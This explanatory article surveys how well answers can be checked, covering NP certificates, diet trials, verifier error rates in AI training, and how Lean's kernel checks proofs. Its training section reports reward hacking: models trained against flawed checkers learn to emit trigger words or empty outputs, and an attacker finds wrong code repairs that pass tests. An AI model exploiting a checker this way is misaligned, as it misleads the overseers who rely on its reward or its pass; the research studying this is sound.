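# How well can answers be checked? From formal proof to ethical judgment

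## What it means to check an answer

Checking an answer means deciding whether a proposed answer is right. Every field has some way of doing this, but the methods differ greatly in reliability and in the time and resources they need. A computer can often check a proof written in a formal language in seconds. Finding out whether a diet prevents heart disease can take thousands of volunteers and most of a decade. A panel of experts can mark an essay in an afternoon, though a second panel might mark it differently. When the question is whether a law is just, philosophers disagree about whether there is a right answer.

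Several fields study checking, but they rarely share a vocabulary. Software testers call whatever delivers the verdict a test oracle, while complexity theorists and AI researchers call it a verifier. The word *checker* covers both and means any procedure that takes an output and returns a verdict on it, whether a program, an experiment, an event, a person or a panel.

### The basic terms

Suppose a programmer writes a routine to sort lists of numbers, and a colleague writes a test program, the checker, to try it out. The *ground truth* is the fact that makes an answer right or wrong, whether or not anyone can find it out. Here, it is whether the routine sorts every possible list correctly. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines ground truth as an imaginary checker that always gives the right answer, and says that nobody can know it except in trivial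 cases.

A *specification* is a written statement of what an output must satisfy to count as correct. For the sorting routine, it might be "the output is in ascending order and contains exactly the numbers of the input". Without the second half, this would be a *partial specification*, one that some wrong outputs also satisfy. A checker using the shortened version would accept a routine that always returns an empty list, even when the input contains numbers. A wrong output that the checker accepts is a *false pass*. The opposite error is a *false rejection*, a right output that the checker refuses. For example, a test that compares text character by character would fail a correct routine for printing "1,2,3" where the colleague had typed "1, 2, 3".

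A checker is *sound* if it never accepts a wrong answer. Barr and colleagues write this as D(a) ⇒ G(a), where D is the checker's acceptance and G is the ground truth. They call the converse, G(a) ⇒ D(a), completeness, which means the checker never rejects a right answer. A checker can easily be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything. Achieving both is hard, and for software tests it is impossible in general.

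A *certificate* is extra evidence, supplied with an answer, that makes the answer quick to check. For example, a reader told only that 8,051 is not prime has to search for a divisor, but a reader also told that 83 divides it can confirm the claim with one division.

### Solving and checking cost different amounts

In his essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei collects examples of answers that are easier to check than to find, and of the reverse. Sudoku is the standard case of an answer that is hard to find and quick to check. The solver must fill a 9 × 9 grid so that each row, column and 3 × 3 box contains every digit from 1 to 9 exactly once, and may try and abandon many fillings. The checker only has to read the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes and make sure that the printed clues are still in place. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) gives the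 usual explanation that finding an answer means searching a vast space of possibilities, while checking means looking at one of them.

Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers is no easier than computing it, because addition involves no search and the checker has to do much the same work again. Recalling a fact is similar, since a person who does not know the answer cannot judge somebody else's. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), a study of language models checking one another's answers, found that checking helped more on Sudoku and several kinds of mathematics problem than on tasks where the checker needs essentially the same knowledge as the solver.

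Sometimes a third party can do the work of checking in advance. A competition problem whose answer is a single number is trivial to mark with an answer key, and the blog post *Rethinking Verifiability* points out that without the key it is almost as hard to mark as to solve. Test cases similarly make programs easier to check. But somebody had to solve the problem to produce the key, so this approach works for examinations and doesn't help with problems that nobody has solved.

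Some claims take a moment to state and years to check. Wei's example is a novel diet, "Eat only bison and broccoli". To test a real diet, the Women's Health Initiative, an American research program, randomly assigned over 48,000 postmenopausal women to a low-fat diet or a comparison group and followed them for an average of 8.1 years. According to the review *Dietary Fats and Chronic Noncommunicable Diseases*, the two groups had the same rates of heart disease and stroke, although official guidelines had recommended eating less fat for decades. Even then, the trial tested a milder diet than its designers intended, because the women were supposed to cut fat from 32% of calories to 20% but cut it by only about 8 points. Long, expensive trials can also be unreliable. According to the Cochrane review *Mediterranean-Style Diet for the Primary and Secondary Prevention of Cardiovascular Disease*,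 the results of a 4.8-year trial of the Mediterranean diet were retracted and reanalyzed because of concerns about how two of its 11 sites had randomized people and because it had included household members who hadn't been randomized.

Tasks can't be sorted once and for all into easy and hard to check, because the difficulty depends on the specification as much as on the task. Wei observes that a website like Instagram takes a team years to write, while any layperson can quickly see whether it works. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, use software to illustrate the reverse: code may be fairly easy to write, but showing rigorously that it has no security holes can require a full audit or a formal proof. Both are right because the same code can be checked against different specifications, such as whether it works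 or whether anyone can break into it.

For AI systems, the gap between the effort of finding an answer and the effort of checking one can be measured. Zeng and colleagues counted how often language models called a web-search tool on BrowseComp, a set of questions that ask for an obscure item meeting several conditions, such as a 1992 video game from a series that appeared in a record book and whose fifth installment was the first with a Chinese dub. The model GLM-4.5 made about 75 calls to find an answer and 18 to check one. On GAIA, a benchmark with easier questions, a second model needed 6.2 calls to find an answer and 5.8 to check it. On BrowseComp, where the gap was wide, checking improved accuracy more than making further attempts did. The majority answer from eight attempts by GLM-4.5 was right on 35.7% of a sample of 100 questions. Increasing the number of attempts to 32 took about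 560 more calls and raised accuracy to 40.8%, while using about 100 calls to check the original eight answers raised it to 45%.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) reports a result that looks similar but calls for more caution. On hard, open-ended mathematics, models judged the steps of their own solutions correctly more often than they had written correct steps. But a model that approved every step would agree with the human annotators on exactly the steps that were right, so its checking score would equal its solving score. The models' higher checking scores therefore show that they did better than blanket approval, but not that they were good checkers.

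### Short certificates and the class NP

If you can check answers to a problem, you can also solve it crudely by testing candidates one after another, but there may be too many to test. Aaronson (2017), in *P =?* *NP*, imagines a jigsaw puzzle with 10<sup>1000</sup> possible arrangements. You could see at a glance whether the pieces fit, but no computer could ever try every arrangement. Whether a much faster method always exists in such cases is the most famous open question in computer science, and stating it requires two definitions.

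P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. NP is the class of problems whose yes-answers have a short certificate: whenever the answer is yes, there is a piece of evidence, not too long, with which a computer can confirm the yes in polynomial time. In Cook (2022), in *The P versus NP Problem*, the condition is

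$$w \in L \iff \exists y\,\big(|y| \le |w|^k \ \text{and}\ R(w,y)\big)$$

Here *w* is the question, *L* is the set of questions whose answer is yes, *y* is the certificate, *R* is the quick check, and the bars denote length. The fixed number *k* limits how long the certificate can be relative to the question. For "is 8,051 composite?" the certificate is 83, and *R* checks that 83 is between 1 and 8,051 and divides 8,051.

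A short certificate may still be very hard to find. In *Comparing the difficulty of factorization and discrete logarithm*, Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues (2020) set a record by splitting a 240-digit number into its prime factors. This took a large computation, but anyone can confirm the result with one multiplication. Much of the encryption on the internet depends on this difference between finding an answer and checking it. Most complexity theorists believe that P and NP are different classes, so that checking is easier than solving for some problems, but nobody has proved it. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* states that Sudoku requires exponential time to solve. This describes the known methods as the grid grows, but a fast method is still conceivable.

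The definition covers only yes-answers, so a correct no may have no short certificate. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, asked whether the whole numbers from 1 to *n* can be divided into two groups so that neither group contains three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*². This is possible up to *n* = 7,824, and the certificate is the division itself, which a computer can check in a second. It becomes impossible at *n* = 7,825, and no single division can show this, because the claim is that every possible division fails. The proof took about two days to produce on 800 processor cores and filled almost 200 terabytes.

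Another team later repeated the exercise with a formally verified checker. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) reports 508 processor-days to find the proof again, 871 to convert it for checking and 2,608 to check it. So even in mathematics, checking can take five times as much processor time as solving. The work is also uneven in Sudoku. One example is enough to show that a puzzle with 17 clues can have a unique solution, but McGuire, Tugemann and Civario needed about 800 processor-years of searching to show that no puzzle with 16 clues does (*There is no 16-Clue Sudoku*, 2012).

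Someone may find a shorter proof about 7,825, but theorists widely conjecture that no-answers to NP problems do not always have short certificates. Cook describes a result showing that this conjecture is equivalent to the claim that no proof system has short proofs of all tautologies, which are logical formulas that are true whatever the truth values of their parts. Some problems do have short certificates for both answers. For example, if the question is whether a number has a divisor, other than 1, no larger than *k*, the certificate for a yes is the divisor, and the certificate for a no is the complete list of the number's prime factors, all larger than *k*.

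In any reliable formal system, some mathematical truths have no proof, however long. In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a mechanical procedure that would settle any mathematical statement, and, as Aaronson recounts, later work showed that there is none. If a reliable system contained a proof of every truth, a machine could settle any statement by going through all possible proofs in order of length until it found a proof of the statement or of its negation. That would be the procedure Hilbert asked for, so no such system can exist.

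Outside mathematics, often nobody can write down *R*, which is a more basic obstacle. Cook gives the examples of designing airplane wings and composing music, and says the question in each case is to what extent we can find an efficient algorithm for recognizing a good result. If P equaled NP, we could automate only the parts of creative work whose results a program can quickly check.

### The fields compared

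The table gives one sample output for each kind of field, with its usual checker and what stays uncertain after a pass.

| Field | Sample output | Usual checker | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematics | A proof that there are infinitely many primes, written in Lean, a formal language for proofs | A small program that checks every step | Whether the formal statement says what the mathematician meant |
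| Proved software | A sorting routine with a formal proof that it meets its specification | The same kind of program | Whether the specification asks for the right thing |
| Tested software | A repair to a website's login page | A set of test cases | Behavior on inputs that nobody tried |
| Empirical science | "A low-fat diet lowers the risk of heart disease" | A controlled experiment, then a repetition | Chance, bias, and whether the result holds for other people |
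| Forecasts | "There is a 70% chance of rain in Oslo tomorrow" | The event, and a scoring formula | Whether the forecaster was skilled or lucky |
| Expert-graded work | A treatment plan for a patient with chest pain | One or more specialists | Whether other specialists would agree |
| Policy and ethics | "Governments should pay people who donate a kidney" | Argument, consultation, a vote | Whether there is a right answer |

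Surveys tend to use coarser categories. *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (2025) classes mathematics and programming as easy to check, and creative writing and healthcare as hard. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) sets a stricter standard for a checker: its acceptances must track the truth, it must take far less work than producing a candidate, and a system trained to fool it must not be able to do so systematically. The paper argues that only proofs, program execution and the rules of games have checkers that meet this standard. Including program execution seems generous. Running a program shows only what it did on the inputs tried, so tested and proved software have separate rows above.

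The bottom rows raise a different problem because people disagree about the same answer. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) calls a task unverifiable when this disagreement is irreducible, and argues that no checker that gives each answer a fixed verdict can be perfectly accurate on such a task. That is true if accuracy means agreeing with those people, because any single verdict contradicts some of them. But one side could still be mistaken. When doctors disagree about a treatment plan, for example, a large enough trial might settle the question.

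Automatic checking matters for AI because developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. A computer has to be able to produce that reward as a number for each attempt, so anyone who can check a task automatically can train a model on it. This is the basis of Wei's claim that AI learns checkable tasks fastest. Weaker checkers produce less improvement. In a simulation in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, choosing the best of 4,096 candidates by scores that correlated at 0.5 with true quality brought only half the improvement of a perfect checker. People also increasingly have to judge work that they could not have done themselves, and certificates in a looser sense can help them. A critique of an answer, or a record of what a program did when it ran, may contain only what an unlimited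 intellect could have worked out from the answer alone, but *Rethinking Verifiability* explains that it can save a checker with limited time a lot of work. The attempt to give human checkers this kind of help is called scalable oversight.

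## How to grade a domain's checkability

Because developers can train a model on whatever a computer can check, several AI researchers have tried to list the features that make a task checkable. Their lists overlap less than one might expect.

### Published gradings

Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* names five properties that make a task easy to check. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is (objective truth). Checking a solution takes seconds (speed), and a checker can handle many at once (scale). The verdict closely tracks the solution's quality (low noise). The checker can also rank solutions to the same problem instead of only passing or failing them (continuous reward). Wei concedes that most benchmarks lack this last property, but averaging pass-or-fail verdicts over many problems gives a usable graded score.

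The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, asks instead how well an AI can practice a task. He wants an environment that is resettable (the AI can start again), efficient (it can make many attempts) and rewardable (a program can score each attempt). He compares this with computing in the 1980s, which took over jobs such as typing and bookkeeping because somebody could write down the rules. With AI, he argues, a program only has to score the result.

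Wei's list has no counterpart to resetting, which is an important omission. A central bank can see what happened to inflation after it raised interest rates, but it can't go back and try a different rate. Karpathy's list leaves out errors, so a process that hands out rewards at random would still count as rewardable. Wei's "low noise" covers errors, but as a single quantity. A checker that rejects half of the right answers might be as noisy as one that accepts half of the wrong answers, yet they cause very different problems.

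The blog post *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* objects to sorting tasks into easy and hard to check, comparing it to sorting birds into ravens and non-ravens. One commenter expects AI to take over tasks that are merely expensive to check much sooner than other hard-to-check tasks. That seems right, because more money can buy more checks but can't get philosophers to agree about justice.

### Seven properties in one list

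The table below merges the gradings and adds what they miss. It leaves out resetting and continuous reward, which help developers train a model but don't affect whether a single verdict is right.

| Property | In Wei's list | In Karpathy's list | Does well | Does badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on what is right | Objective truth | No | Who won a chess game | Whether a law is just |
| False-pass rate | Part of low noise | No | Formal proofs | Answers graded by a language model |
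| False-rejection rate | Part of low noise | No | Multiple-choice questions | Free-text answers compared with a key |
| Cost | Scale | Efficient, rewardable | Running a test suite | Diet trials |
| Delay | Speed | Efficient | Sudoku | Ten-year forecasts |
| How much of what matters the check covers | Part of low noise | No | Sudoku | Summaries checked only for length |
| Resistance to a producer that searches for errors | No | No | Formal proofs | Answers graded by a language model |

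Sudoku does well on every criterion, but most domains don't. Nearly everyone will accept the official count as settling a forecast of Norway's population in 2036, and looking it up will take almost no effort, but the count is ten years away. An essay graded by a language model gets its grade within seconds, but readers may disagree with the grade, and a student who knows the model's habits can tailor the essay to get a higher one. The essay is easier to check for training an AI, which takes thousands of verdicts, while the forecast is easier for someone who wants to know whether one particular answer was right. A domain's checkability is therefore a profile of grades across the criteria, and any ranking of domains depends on what the checker is for.

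Even for a single task, the profile changes with the checker. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of the checkers used in training language models. On MATH-500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, a rule-based program that compared final answers with a key rejected 10.4% of the right answers and accepted none of the wrong ones. A language model doing the same job rejected 16.2% of the right answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. On average, rule-based programs accept 86% to 93% of right answers to mathematics problems but only 35% to 58% of right answers to general science questions, presumably because the science answers can be worded in more ways.

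### How far to trust a pass

Someone who receives an accepted answer wants to know how likely it is to be right. Three quantities determine this. The *base rate*, *p*, is the share of outputs that are right before any check. The *true-pass rate*, *t*, is the share of right outputs that the checker accepts, so the false-rejection rate is 1 − *t*. The false-pass rate, *f*, is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. Of all outputs, a share *pt* are right and accepted, and a share (1 − *p*)*f* are wrong and accepted. The probability that an accepted output is right is therefore

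$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{accepted})=\frac{p\,t}{p\,t+(1-p)\,f}$$

Suppose an AI system proposes 10,000 answers to hard problems, 100 of them are right, and the checker accepts all 100. With a false-pass rate of 5%, the checker also accepts 495 of the 9,900 wrong answers, so only 100 of the 595 accepted answers, or about 17%, are right. With a false-pass rate of one in a million, it would accept a wrong answer in only about one such batch in a hundred, and about 99.99% of accepted answers would be right.

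The base rate matters just as much. If half of the proposed answers were right, the checker with the 5% false-pass rate would deliver accepted answers that are right 95% of the time. A checker that works well on homework can thus be nearly useless on open research problems, without having changed at all. The odds form of the same formula shows why:

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{accepted})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{accepted})}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{t}{f}$$

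A pass multiplies the odds that the answer is right by *t*/*f*, which is 20 in this example. If the odds start at 1 to 99, a pass raises them to 20 to 99, so the answer is still probably wrong.

False rejections do less damage when the false-pass rate is tiny. If the checker with the one-in-a-million false-pass rate rejected half of the right answers, an accepted answer would still be right 99.98% of the time. The user would lose some good answers and have to wait for more, but could trust the answers it accepted.

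A very low false-pass rate is hard to establish by testing. If a checker has correctly rejected *n* randomly chosen wrong outputs in a row, the usual 95% upper limit on its false-pass rate is about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million wrong outputs, which is feasible for a program but not for a panel of doctors. The limit also applies only to wrong outputs of the kind tested, so it may not hold if someone is searching for other kinds that would pass.

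### What happens when the producer keeps trying

A false-pass rate of 0.1% is often safe for a single answer, but the risk grows with repeated attempts. If a producer submits *N* independent wrong answers and the false-pass rate is *f*, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*N*</sup>. For 1,000 attempts at *f* = 0.1%, this is 63%. At one in a million, 1,000 attempts have only a 0.1% chance, and reaching 63% would take about a million attempts, which a computer may be able to make in an afternoon.

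Real attempts are rarely independent. Resubmitting a wrong answer to a test suite gains nothing because the suite returns the same verdict, but a producer that learns from each rejection can do better than chance. Gupta and Joshi describe an automated attacker that looked for wrong repairs that would pass the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark with known flaws. It succeeded on 18.4% of the sampled tasks with a single attempt and on 28.5% when it could keep revising.

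Honest producers run into false passes as well. Many AI systems generate several answers and submit one that the checker accepts. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives how often this works. If *s* = *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f* is the chance that the checker accepts any one attempt, and the system submits a randomly chosen accepted attempt out of *N*, the probability of submitting a right answer is

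$$S_N=\frac{p\,t}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

The bracket is the chance that the checker accepts at least one attempt, and it approaches 1 as *N* grows. The fraction in front is the probability that an accepted output is right, which doesn't depend on *N*. Iyengar calls this fraction the precision ceiling. In the earlier example, with *p* = 1%, *t* = 1 and *f* = 5%, ten attempts give a 7.7% chance of submitting a right answer and 100 attempts give 16.8%, which is practically the ceiling. A batch of 100 attempts contains at least one right answer 63% of the time, but the checker also accepts some wrong answers, and the system can't distinguish them from right ones.

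This limit can keep a weak model from catching up with a strong one through repeated sampling. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had language models write at least 200 programs for each problem in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. They used the benchmark's original tests as the checker and a much larger set of tests as the ground truth. Among programs that passed the original tests, those by weaker models were more often wrong. Even with unlimited attempts, some weak models could not match a single attempt by the stronger GPT-4o, because their programs that passed the original tests were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts.

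Stroebl and colleagues then counted a right program as a gain of 1 and a wrong program that passed as a loss of 0 to 8. When there was a penalty for wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free. For a weak model and a high enough penalty, it was zero. Problems that need many attempts tend to be the hard ones, so a program that finally passes on the fortieth try is more likely to be wrong than one that passes on the first.

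Iyengar reports that on HumanEval's original tests, the false-pass rate rises with the strength of the model, from 1.5% for the weak Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. He presents this as a replication of the 2024 result. Both findings can be true, although they seem opposed, because the studies use different denominators. Stroebl and colleagues mainly measured what share of accepted programs are wrong, while Iyengar measured what share of wrong programs the tests accept. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and 2% of its wrong programs pass, while a strong model is right 90% of the time and 30% of its wrong programs pass. If all right programs pass, accepted programs are right about 85% of the time for the weak model and 97% for the strong one. The strong model's mistakes are subtler, but it makes far fewer of them. The false-pass rate therefore depends on both the checker and the producer,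 so users need to measure it again whenever the producer changes.

Asking more checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar studied eight language models that judged answers to MATH-500, and found that a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight. Taking the majority of nine verdicts, each from a randomly chosen judge, raised the acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. The ratio *t*/*f* hardly changed, and neither did the share of problems for which the system submitted a right answer. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same procedure cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and, with 64 attempts per question, raised the success rate by 4.8 percentage points.

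### Training against a checker that errs

In training, a false pass can change what the model does next. One might expect training to need an even better checker than the acceptance of a single answer does, but if the errors are random it needs a much worse one. With random errors, the average reward is *t* for a right attempt and *f* for a wrong one. The usual training methods compare attempts at the same problem with one another, so what guides learning is the difference

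$$J=t-f$$

Statisticians call this Youden's index, or *J*. The language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and 83.8% of right ones has a *J* of about 0.5. If only 1% of answers were right, an answer it accepted would have about a 2.5% chance of being right, which is too low to rely on. But a right answer is still more likely to be rewarded than a wrong one, and the effect of that difference accumulates over thousands of attempts.

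*Rate or Fate?* (2026) models this mathematically, with kinds of right and wrong reasoning competing like populations under natural selection. If *J* is positive, the wrong kinds die out, and the checker's errors mainly change how long this takes. If *J* is zero, neither right nor wrong reasoning has an advantage, and if *J* is negative, wrong reasoning takes over. According to Gupta and Joshi, experiments on writing code agree with the prediction, except that false passes do somewhat more harm than false rejections at the same *J*.

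Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, deliberately corrupted a checker while training an 8-billion-parameter model on basic Python problems. They picked problems at random, at a set rate, and inverted the verdicts on every attempt at those problems. At rates up to 20%, the model scored within 1 percentage point of one trained without corruption, although at 20% the confidence interval still allows a loss of almost 3 points. At 40%, its performance dropped sharply. This kind of corruption is mild because the problems with inverted verdicts push the model in exactly the wrong direction, and the more numerous intact problems push it back. When they inverted individual verdicts instead, a rate of 10% lowered the score by 3 to 5 points, though each of these results comes from only one or two training runs.

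The reassuring results no longer hold when the model can learn to trigger the checker's error. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Egashira and colleagues that trained a model on arithmetic tasks using a checker with a planted flaw. When the word "python" triggered a false pass, the trained model solved only 0.6% of problems, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the trigger was opening with "Certainly", the share stalled at 64.3%. The model did not exploit a flaw that worked only half of the time, because solving the problems earned more reward. In another case, where the checker was a language model, 94% of the trained model's outputs ended up containing only the phrase "Thought Process:".

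Measuring *J* before training would not have caught this, because an untrained model rarely produces the trigger by chance. As training makes the trigger more common, *f* rises and *J* can turn negative. This is why the list of properties has a separate row for resistance to search.

A positive *J* isn't always enough, even when the model has no such trick to learn. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a checker that passed 20% of wrong answers. It rejected 5% of right answers in standard formats and 45% of those in other formats, such as decimals. *J* was positive for both kinds of format, but training lowered the model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 20.3% to 17.6%. When each reward *r* was replaced with (*r* − *f*)/(*t* − *f*), which averages 1 for right answers and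 0 for wrong ones, the score after training was 31.2%. This correction requires a reasonable estimate of both error rates, which developers seldom have.

Real test suites seem to fall between these cases. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment (its analysis was fixed in advance) on suites that accept too many programs. Training did not multiply the false passes, which is what one would expect with a positive *J*. But close to half of the reward given to programs that stricter tests reject went to programs with real bugs. These bugs were concentrated in tasks that the researchers could identify beforehand, and an average over all tasks would have hidden them.

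### The verifier's law

Wei's essay concludes that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how checkable the task is, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is solvable and easy to check. He calls this the verifier's law. The second claim is hard to refute because it has no deadline and any failure could mean that the task was not solvable. But Wei also makes a firmer prediction that within "the next few years" AI will solve any solvable problem that has all five of his properties.

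Progress on hard mathematics since then fits that prediction well. The research organization Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems whose answers a program can check. The technology outlet QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that the best AI score was about 5% at the set's launch in July 2025 and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026. The scores come from different versions because Epoch replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, but corrections can't account for a rise of that size.

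As further evidence for the law, Wei points out that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, and that most of them are easy to check. But he adds that a benchmark without the first four of his properties would struggle to become popular. Because a benchmark is a task with a checker attached, a list of solved benchmarks can include hardly any tasks that are hard to check. Testing the law would also require knowing how fast AI improves at those tasks, and nobody has a good score for them.

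Benchmark scores can also exaggerate what training achieved. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared published gains with those measured when the trained and untrained models had the same number of attempts and the same version of the test. Several gains shrank greatly or disappeared. Some studies they review suggest that training mostly teaches a model to pick out answers it could already produce, while others find that longer training leads to solutions the original model does not reach by repeated sampling. Tu and colleagues still consider training on checkable tasks effective, but they treat claims of better reasoning as provisional.

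Domains also differ in how much money and data they attract. AI companies have spent heavily on coding, which is easy to check but also easy to sell, and programmers had already put enormous amounts of code online. The investment firm Founder Collective contrasts competition mathematics, a hard but checkable task that AI has solved, with translation from Tlingit, which is easy for a native speaker but which nobody can check at scale. But Tlingit, an Indigenous language of Alaska and western Canada, has few speakers and little written text. AI might translate it badly even with a perfect checker, so the example doesn't show whether the difference comes from checkability or from money and data.

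Experiments that change only the checker avoid both problems, since the task, the data and the budget stay the same. Plesner and colleagues ran one by replacing the test suite with a language model that predicted whether each program would pass. The model being trained scored 0.49 before training and reached 0.90 with the real tests, 0.87 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.70 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. These are mostly single runs on one kind of task, but they are better evidence that checkers matter than any list of solved benchmarks. They don't support the word "proportional", though, because in the corruption experiments the model lost only about 2 points at an error rate of 30% but far more at 40%. A single number also can't describe how checkable a task is, because a rare error that the model can exploit does more damage than a frequent random one.

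AI has also improved at tasks without an exact checker. For example, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters. Persuasion is only a partial exception, because researchers can still check it, though slowly and noisily, by asking people for their opinions before and after a conversation. Karpathy expects tasks that no program can score to lag behind, but says that models may still learn them by imitating people or by generalizing from other training. If skills learned on mathematics and code carry over well to tasks such as writing or giving advice, a task's checkability will predict less well how soon AI can do it.

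## How a proof checker works and what it guarantees

Proof assistants are programs that check mathematical proofs once someone has written the statement and the proof in a formal language. The most widely used is Lean. A small part of the program, called the *kernel*, checks the proof, and the main reason to trust formal proofs is that the kernel has so little to do. In the summer of 2026, people working with AI models found several ways to make the kernel accept false theorems, which revived an old dispute about how much its acceptance of a proof is worth.

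### One theorem from statement to verdict

If *a* < *b*, *b* < *c* and *c* < *d*, then *a* < *d*. A Lean user might write this theorem and its proof as follows, where `Nat` is the type of the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on):

```lean
theorem chain (a b c d : Nat)
    (h₁ : a < b) (h₂ : b < c) (h₃ : c < d) : a < d := by
  refine Nat.lt_trans ?_ h₃
  exact Nat.lt_trans h₁ h₂
```

The first two lines are the statement. They introduce four numbers and three assumptions, `h₁` to `h₃`, and end with the claim. The other two lines are *tactics*, which are instructions for building a proof. Both use `Nat.lt_trans`, a library theorem that *n* < *m* and *m* < *k* imply *n* < *k*. The first tactic reduces the goal to *a* < *c*, since `h₃` is the assumption that *c* < *d*, and the second proves *a* < *c* from the other two assumptions. A person or a language model can write tactics like these. Some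 tactics search for a proof automatically, and one of them, `omega`, would prove this theorem on its own.

A program called the *elaborator* carries out the tactics and fills in whatever the author left implicit, such as which three numbers each use of `Nat.lt_trans` is about. The result is a *proof term*, one expression that contains the whole proof:

```lean
fun a b c d h₁ h₂ h₃ =>
  @Nat.lt_trans a c d (@Nat.lt_trans a b c h₁ h₂) h₃
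```

The kernel checks this term. Lean treats every statement as a type and a proof of the statement as a value of that type, much as 7 is a value of the type `Nat`. Checking a proof is therefore the same kind of task as making sure that a program never passes a name to a function that expects a number. Here the kernel works from the inside out:

1. For the numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, `Nat.lt_trans` requires a proof of *a* < *b* and a proof of *b* < *c*. The assumptions `h₁` and `h₂` have exactly these types, so the expression in parentheses is a proof of *a* < *c*.
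2. For *a*, *c* and *d*, it requires proofs of *a* < *c* and *c* < *d*. The expression from the first step and `h₃` fit, so the second line as a whole is a proof of *a* < *d*.
3. The opening `fun` makes this an argument about any four numbers that satisfy the three assumptions. The kernel compares the result with the statement of the theorem, finds that they match, and accepts.

If the author had swapped `h₁` and `h₂`, the first step would have received a proof of *b* < *c* where it required one of *a* < *b*. The elaborator would normally catch this error first, but the kernel checks the types independently.

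Longer proofs mostly use more of the same kinds of step, but the kernel also has two harder tasks. It sometimes has to compute, for example to check that 2 + 2 and 4 are the same number. It also has to check the definition of each new *inductive type* (a type defined by listing the ways to construct its members) and work out the matching rule of induction. `Nat` is an inductive type with two constructors, zero and "the next number". Several of the 2026 bugs were in the parts of the kernel that do these two tasks.

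### Why nobody has to trust the author

If a bug in a tactic produces a bad proof term, the kernel will reject it. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026), which describes an AI system that attaches Lean proofs to its patent analyses, therefore treats even Lean's proof-building machinery as untrusted. The tactics, the elaborator and the main library together contain millions of lines of code, and any of them could contain a mistake. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a project in which no human reviews the proofs. The project relies on the kernel and the statement being proved, so it doesn't matter which model wrote the proof or how fluently the model explained it.

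This lets strangers collaborate on a scale that refereeing could not support. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) took 4,694 short algebraic laws, such as *x* · *y* = *y* · *x*, and asked for each of the 22,028,942 ordered pairs whether the first law implies the second. Earlier online collaborations in mathematics had relied on human moderators to review each contribution. In this project, participants submitted proofs in Lean, some of their own and many from automatic tools, and Lean checked them all. About 37% of the implications turned out to be true. The hardest false one took several months to refute, and its formal refutation is just over 4,000 lines long.

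The principle behind this arrangement is called the *de Bruijn criterion*, after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, who began building a proof-checking system in the late 1960s. A proof assistant meets the criterion if it produces proofs that a separate, simple program can check. A skeptic should be able to read that program or write their own. Nanoda, a checker for Lean that Chris Bailey wrote independently in the programming language Rust, has fewer than 5,000 lines. The kernel of HOL Light, an older proof assistant with a simpler logic, has about 500.

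*Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) explains that a pass from the kernel shows that the statement in the file is a theorem of Lean's logic, and that concluding the statement is true generally requires the logic to be sound. Consistency, a weaker condition, is enough for statements whose counterexamples could be confirmed by a finite calculation, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the conjecture were false, Lean's logic could prove that by carrying out the calculation for a counterexample. If the logic also proved the conjecture, it would be inconsistent. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent logic that contains enough arithmetic, as Lean's does, can't prove its own consistency.

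All this concerns the formal statement, which may differ from what the mathematician meant.

### Axioms, placeholders and stricter checks

Lean users can write `sorry` in place of a missing part of a proof and keep working. The editor shows a warning on the theorem that contains the `sorry`, but it still puts a blue double check, its mark of approval, next to a finished theorem that depends on the unfinished one. Users can find such gaps by typing `#print axioms` and the theorem's name. The command lists everything the theorem assumes without proof, including what it inherits from other theorems, and an inherited `sorry` appears as an axiom called `sorryAx`.

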